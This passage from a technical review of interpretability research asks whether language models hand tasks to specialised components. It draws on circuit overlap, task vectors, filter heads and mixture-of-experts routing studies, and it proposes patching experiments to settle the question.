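Two circuits may overlap because the model uses the same computation for both tasks, or because the method counts parts so large that a single part can contain two different computations. Li and Subramani treat low specificity as a limitation of circuit discovery, but also suggest that training may favour general parts that support many behaviours.

Much of the overlap in whole MLP blocks comes from failing to separate the neurons that different tasks use. The cut-offs force many of the blocks into every circuit, but the important neurons within them mostly differ between tasks. The blocks may still have some general function, because removing the neurons important for one task also lowers accuracy on another, even though the circuits share almost none of them. This could mean that the neurons have a general role, or simply that removing about 2,000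 important neurons damages a model.

The evidence for real reuse is stronger for some attention heads. The overlap that Merullo and colleagues found involves no MLP blocks and is far above chance, and their intervention had the predicted effects on later heads. But both of their tasks require the model to copy one of several options from the text, so the overlap doesn't show that heads are equally general across unrelated tasks. In Llama-3.2-3B, addition shares 8 heads with an average task, which suggests that heads are usually less general than that.

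None of the three studies includes subtraction, which would be the most useful task to add to Li and Subramani's six. In the small networks of Quirke and colleagues, addition and subtraction share many nodes but represent carries and borrows in different directions. If a language model does the same, the two operations should share heads and MLP blocks but use different features. If the features for addition and subtraction also overlapped much more with each other than with those for logic or science questions, the model would probably be reusing part of its arithmetic.

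## Whether language models hand tasks to specialised parts

Li and Subramani found that a language model adds numbers and evaluates logical expressions with mostly different neurons. It is tempting to infer that the model identifies the task and hands it to the parts that specialise in it. The results from small networks seem to support this, by the following argument:

1. Small networks that do several tasks contain a task signal, and changing it changes what they compute.
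2. Ablation, patching and learned masks find the parts that a network really uses for each task.
3. Large language models face the same pressures as small networks, with many tasks to learn and a limited number of neurons.
4. Therefore, separate circuits in a language model show that it delegates.

Even if all three premises are true, they don't show that language models hand tasks to specialised parts. A network can have a task signal and separate circuits without delegating, if it computes the answer to every task and then discards the ones it doesn't need. Whether the premises are true still matters because it determines how much of the research on small networks applies to large ones.

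### Inferring the task from the input

An operator such as "+" specifies the task, but a language model often has to infer it from the text. Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026), in *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, studied how a two-layer transformer does this. They trained it on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of transition probabilities. The network had to predict the next state without being told which of $K$ chains had produced the sequence.

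A network has two good ways to predict the next state of a Markov chain. It can count which states have followed the current one so far, which works for any chain. Or it can identify the chain and use transition probabilities stored in its weights, which works only for chains from training but needs a shorter sequence.

When the network identifies the chain, its first layer turns each pair of neighbouring states into a vector $\lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i)$. Attention in the second layer then averages these vectors over the sequence:

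$$\varphi_n = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lambda(s_{i-1}, s_i).$$

The second MLP combines this average, the task vector, with the current state to predict the next state. The vectors have to represent pairs of consecutive states because single states may not distinguish the chains. For example, ABABABAB and AABBAABB both contain four As and four Bs, but only the second contains AA.

Gibson and colleagues copied the task vector from the network's run on a sequence produced by one chain into its run on a sequence from another chain. The network then predicted according to the first chain's probabilities. This is direct evidence of a task signal, which the network built without a task token.

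The same MLP handles every chain, so this experiment doesn't provide evidence of delegation. Different neurons within the MLP might serve different chains, but the experiment can't show whether they do. It also can't show whether the MLP computes one prediction or several, because the patch changes the signal before the MLP runs.

The network also used a task signal only under some conditions. When trained on fewer than about 94 chains, it learned to identify them. With more, it first learned the counting method, which needs no task vector, and switched to identifying chains only after further training. The researchers estimate by extrapolation that it would never switch above about 7,000 chains. A large language model is trained on far more varied tasks but also has far more room to store them, so we can't assume that it identifies each one.

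### Task vectors in language models

The idea that a vector can represent a task comes from 2023 work on language models, which introduced the terms "task vector" and "function vector". A model forms such a vector when it reads a few worked examples, such as pairs of words with opposite meanings. Copying the vector into the model's activations on a prompt without examples can make it do the same task.

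Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, propose that a task vector acts as a single worked example, formed as a linear combination of the examples in the prompt. If so, it should fail on tasks that one example can't specify. Suppose the task is to multiply an input by an unknown matrix. From one example with input $x$ and output $y$, a simple linear model can build the matrix $yx^\top$. This matrix has rank one and turns every input into a multiple of $y$, so it can't represent a rule whose outputs vary in two independent directions. Dong and colleagues predicted that task vectors would fail on high-rank mappings and confirmed this in practical language models.

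If a task vector is a condensed example, later layers may infer the rule from it with the same general mechanism they use for ordinary examples, without selecting a specialised circuit. Task vectors would then be weaker evidence that the model delegates tasks to specialised parts.

### Heads that filter a list

Much of the evidence from large models casts doubt on the premise that researchers can find the parts a model really uses, since circuits made of heads and MLP layers have low specificity. Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) present a more convincing case in *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*. They gave Llama-70B a list of items followed by a question, such as which item is a fruit. At the end of the prompt, certain heads in the middle layers attended mainly to the right item.

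An attention head compares a query vector at the current position with a key vector at each earlier position, and attends most where the two match best. In a filter head, the query encodes the condition ("is this a fruit?") and the keys encode what each item is. When researchers copied the query from a prompt asking for a fruit into a prompt with a different list that asked for a vehicle, the head's attention moved from the vehicle to the fruit in that list.

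Changing one head often wasn't enough to change the model's answer, because other heads counteracted the change. The researchers therefore used a learned mask to find a set of heads that could together change the answer. For the task of picking an item by category, the mask selected 79 heads. When the queries of all 79 were copied, the model ranked the item that met the copied condition above every other item in 86% of cases.

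The same 79 heads also worked for some other conditions.

| Condition | Cases in which the copied condition determined the choice |
|---|---|
| Type of object | 86% |
| Person's profession | 84% |
| Country of a landmark | 58% |
| Person's nationality | 50% |
| Rhymes with a given word | 4% |

The heads evidently filter by meaning rather than sound. For landmarks and nationalities, success rose by about ten points when the prompt first led the model to recall the relevant facts, so part of the difficulty was in recalling information about the items. The copied condition also worked when the new list was in another format or language, and success stayed near 80% with seven wrong items in the list.

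Copying the query still worked 80% of the time when the original list contained no fruit, which suggests that the query contains a general condition and not a particular answer such as "apple". Adding the queries for "fruit" and "vehicle" produced a query for either, which worked 65% of the time. The researchers also tested the keys by copying the fruit query and swapping the fruit's key with that of an unrelated item. The model then selected the unrelated item 78% of the time.

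Researchers searched for filter heads separately in six tasks, then ablated those heads by making them attend only to the start-of-text marker. The model answered all the test questions correctly before the ablation.

| Task | Filter heads | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the matching item | 79 | 22.5% | 99.6% |
| Pick it by multiple choice | 45 | 0.4% | 100% |
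| Pick the first match | 81 | 13.1% | 97.3% |
| Pick the last match | 145 | 9.2% | 99.4% |
| Count the matches | 64 | 89.8% | 99.2% |
| Check whether there is a match | 21 | 98.6% | 99.2% |

The four selection tasks need these heads, which make up less than 3% of the model's total. The 0.4% on multiple choice is far below chance, so that ablation may also have disrupted how the model gives its answer. Heads from one selection task mostly worked in the others, although those from multiple choice transferred less well. Heads from the counting task partly worked for selection, but heads from the selection tasks failed at counting. Counting may therefore use some of the same filtering plus additional steps.

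Sen Sharma and colleagues also tested the heads that carry function vectors. Copying these heads' queries determined the choice in only 0.2% of cases, so they aren't filter heads. They may still play a part in filtering, because function vectors come from the heads' outputs, which this test doesn't copy.

### Marking items in advance

When the question came before the list, copying the queries had almost no effect. The model could check each item while reading the list and mark the ones that matched, so at the end of the prompt it only had to find the marked item.

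To test this, the researchers planted a mark on the wrong item. For example, if the list was "apple, bus, hammer, shirt" and the prompt asked for a vehicle, they would replace the internal vectors for "hammer" with those from a run that asked for a tool. They would replace the vectors for every other item with those from runs in which that item didn't match, so that only "hammer" carried a mark. At the end of the prompt, they also copied in the state from a run that asked for a fruit, one layer at a time. When they did this in early or middle layers, the model chose the hammer, although neither question had asked for a tool. When the question came after the list, planted marks had little influence.

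The order of the list and the question matters because a token in these models can draw only on earlier tokens. If the list comes first, the model has to encode the items without knowing which property is relevant, so it must compute properties that many possible questions could need and select among them later. If the question comes first, the model can compute only the relevant property. The same model may therefore be closer to the compute-all design on one prompt and to the select-first design on another.

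### Do filter heads show delegation?

Filter heads meet the requirement that later components use a signal about the task, if we count the condition, such as being a fruit, as part of the task. They don't meet the requirement that changing the signal changes which components perform the task, at least when the question changes from fruit to vehicles. The same heads handle both questions but attend to different items. Li and McClelland's small network handled its list tasks in much the same way.

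Selecting and counting are a more promising pair of tasks, because ablation affects them very differently. But the researchers always kept the task the same and changed only the condition, for example from counting vehicles to counting fruit. They didn't change the instruction from counting to selecting and check whether the model used different heads.

There is also no evidence that unselected components stay inactive. Filter heads stay partly active even when the model relies on marks. When the researchers copied queries from prompts that began with the question into prompts that ended with it, those queries still determined the choice in 40% of cases. This shows that a component can prepare its part of an answer even when the model gets that answer mostly from elsewhere. It isn't a case of one task's components running during another task, because both routes lead to the same answer.

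### Models with a built-in router

The premise about shared pressures is the weakest of the three, because similar pressures don't guarantee similar solutions. Even small networks trained on the same sorting task can develop different circuits. Mixture-of-experts models provide a more direct test because they contain a router, whose only function is to select other parts of the model.

In these models, a set of smaller networks called experts replaces the MLP in each layer. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, write the usual form as

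$$g = P h, \qquad \mathrm{MoE}(h) = \sum_{e \in S} s_e\, \mathrm{FFN}_e(h).$$

Here $h$ is the vector for one token, $P$ is the router's matrix, and $g$ contains one score for each expert. The set $S$ contains the $k$ experts with the highest scores. Only these run, and the layer adds up their outputs with weights $s_e$ based on the scores. If four experts score 2, 1, 0 and −1 and $k$ is 2, the first two run. A softmax over their scores would give them weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

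In a mixture-of-experts model, a routed expert computes nothing unless the router selects it. Routed experts therefore meet the hardest condition for delegation by design, although attention heads and, in some models, shared experts still run on every token. The remaining question is whether the router selects experts by task.

In *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers*, Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) set out to prove that a transformer can send different tasks to different experts. In their model, a task consists of sentence templates and a table of facts. One task might have the template "… is in …" and a table that pairs Paris with France. Another might have the template "… is spoken widely in …" and a table that pairs Hindi with India. One attention head extracts the template and another extracts the subject. The router uses only the template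 to choose an expert, which then supplies the next word or fact.

Each expert needs at most $L\,T_k + N$ neurons, where $L$ is the maximum template length, $T_k$ is the number of templates for the task, and $N$ is a limit on the number of facts per task. With five templates of up to ten words and 200 facts, that is about 250 neurons. In the same construction, an ordinary layer that stores 50 such tasks would need up to about 12,500 neurons. However, the proof does not cover cases such as "Paris is", where both templates look the same so far and a router that uses only the template can't yet distinguish the tasks.

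The paper proves that such a model exists, but its experiments suggest that ordinary training doesn't find it. The researchers trained one-layer models on facts from a public database. With the ordinary training loss, each task's tokens were spread over many experts. A standard penalty for uneven use of experts didn't change this. Only an additional loss that used task labels to train the router sent each task mainly to one expert. All three versions were about equally accurate, so these models were under little pressure to separate the tasks.

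### What experts specialise in

In larger models, routing depends on more than the identity of the token. *Probing Semantic Routing in Large Mixture-of-Expert Models* (2025) compared pairs of sentences that use the same word, either in the same sense or in different senses. The choice of experts depended on the sense in every model tested, most strongly in the middle layers. In *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts* (2026), 86% of the experts chosen for "bank" differed between a text about rivers and one about finance.

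Whether experts correspond to tasks is less clear. *The Illusion of Specialization* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) divided a multiple-choice test into nine domains, such as mathematics, law and biology. In three models, the sets of most-used experts for different domains overlapped by about 0.87 on average. But unless stated otherwise, the paper used the router's scores only at the last token of each prompt. That token is probably similar across subjects in a multiple-choice test, so much of the overlap may reflect the format. *MoE Lens* (2026) also found little specialisation by domain, with only a few experts in DeepSeekMoE strongly preferred for any domain.

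Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick explain routing by the similarity of token vectors. The router multiplies each token's vector by a fixed matrix, so similar vectors get similar scores. Texts from different domains tend to have different vectors and therefore tend to use different experts, but the vectors also reflect things other than domain. The researchers recorded which experts processed solutions to 30 competition problems, written by 60 language models. Different models' solutions to the same problem shared about 60% of their most-used experts, roughly the same share as one model's solutions to different problems. The way a solution is written seems to affect routing about as much as the problem does. All the problems were mathematical, though, so this comparison can't show whether mathematics as a whole has its own experts.

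Routing can also change when a model moves from reading a prompt to answering it. In its later layers, gpt-oss-20b used nearly the same experts to read a difficult exam question and a passage about Wimbledon. The experts diverged only once it began to answer the question.

Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that experts specialise in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in the typesetting language LaTeX. They used a language model to describe each expert from examples, then wrote new prompts to test the descriptions. For instance, an expert that helps complete set phrases should raise the score of "room" after "the elephant in the". The experts were usually among the largest contributors on the prompts written to test them, and the router didn't select them for 80% of the control prompts. The researchers call this causal evidence, but they only measured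 how much each expert's output favoured the target word. They didn't remove the expert to see whether the model could do without it.

These operations are much smaller than tasks like addition. The closest match to such a task in the recent measurements is an expert that *SAE Interprets MoE* (2026) labels "Arithmetic and polynomial". A language model generated the label from a weighted list of words associated with the expert. An expert that covers arithmetic in general might serve both addition and subtraction, and the choice between them would then have to happen elsewhere.

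A task might also correspond to a sequence of experts over several layers. In *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) split each token's vector into a part that affects the router's scores and a part that can't. In most layers, each token's language, identity and position were mainly in the part that can't affect routing. Individual experts served unrelated purposes, but tokens that followed the same path through nine layers had related meanings. One path grouped the English word "overseas" with two Chinese words for the same idea.

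With 32 experts per layer, there are about 35 trillion possible nine-step paths, so tokens that share one are bound to be similar in some way. Comparing the two parts of the vector is more informative. When the researchers grouped tokens by the part that affects routing, samples of ten contained an average of 4.3 distinct tokens. When they grouped them by the other part, the average was 1.1, so the groups were mostly one token repeated. Routing therefore seems to follow what a token does in its context, which is broader than the token's identity but narrower than the task.

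### A test that would settle the question

Selecting and counting would be good tasks for a direct test in an ordinary language model. A researcher could run the model on "how many of these are fruit?" and, one layer at a time, replace the signal for counting with the signal for selecting, taking the same precautions as with the hypothetical networks that add and sort.

The change could be made after the filter heads have run. If the model still names the fruit in its own list, and ablating those heads prevents this, then the heads had already found the fruit while the model was counting. If the change works only when it is made before the filter heads run, that would be evidence for delegation.

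Researchers can run another test on mixture-of-experts models by overriding the router. They could give the model "7+2=" but make it use the experts it selects for "7-2=". If the answer changes from 9 to 5, the choice of experts determines the operation. If it stays at 9, the operation is determined elsewhere. Ye and colleagues suggest changing the part of the vector that affects routing, and leave open how this would affect the model's behaviour. The selected experts also process that part, so changing it would alter their input as well as the selection, a problem that overriding the router avoids.

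A brief search found no published example of either test in a large language model, though someone may have run one. The closest result comes from layer-by-layer patching by Sen Sharma and colleagues. Copying the state at the end of the prompt transferred the condition in early layers and the finished choice in later ones. But the original and altered runs used the same list and task, so the experiment couldn't show whether the model also computes answers to tasks it wasn't asked to do.
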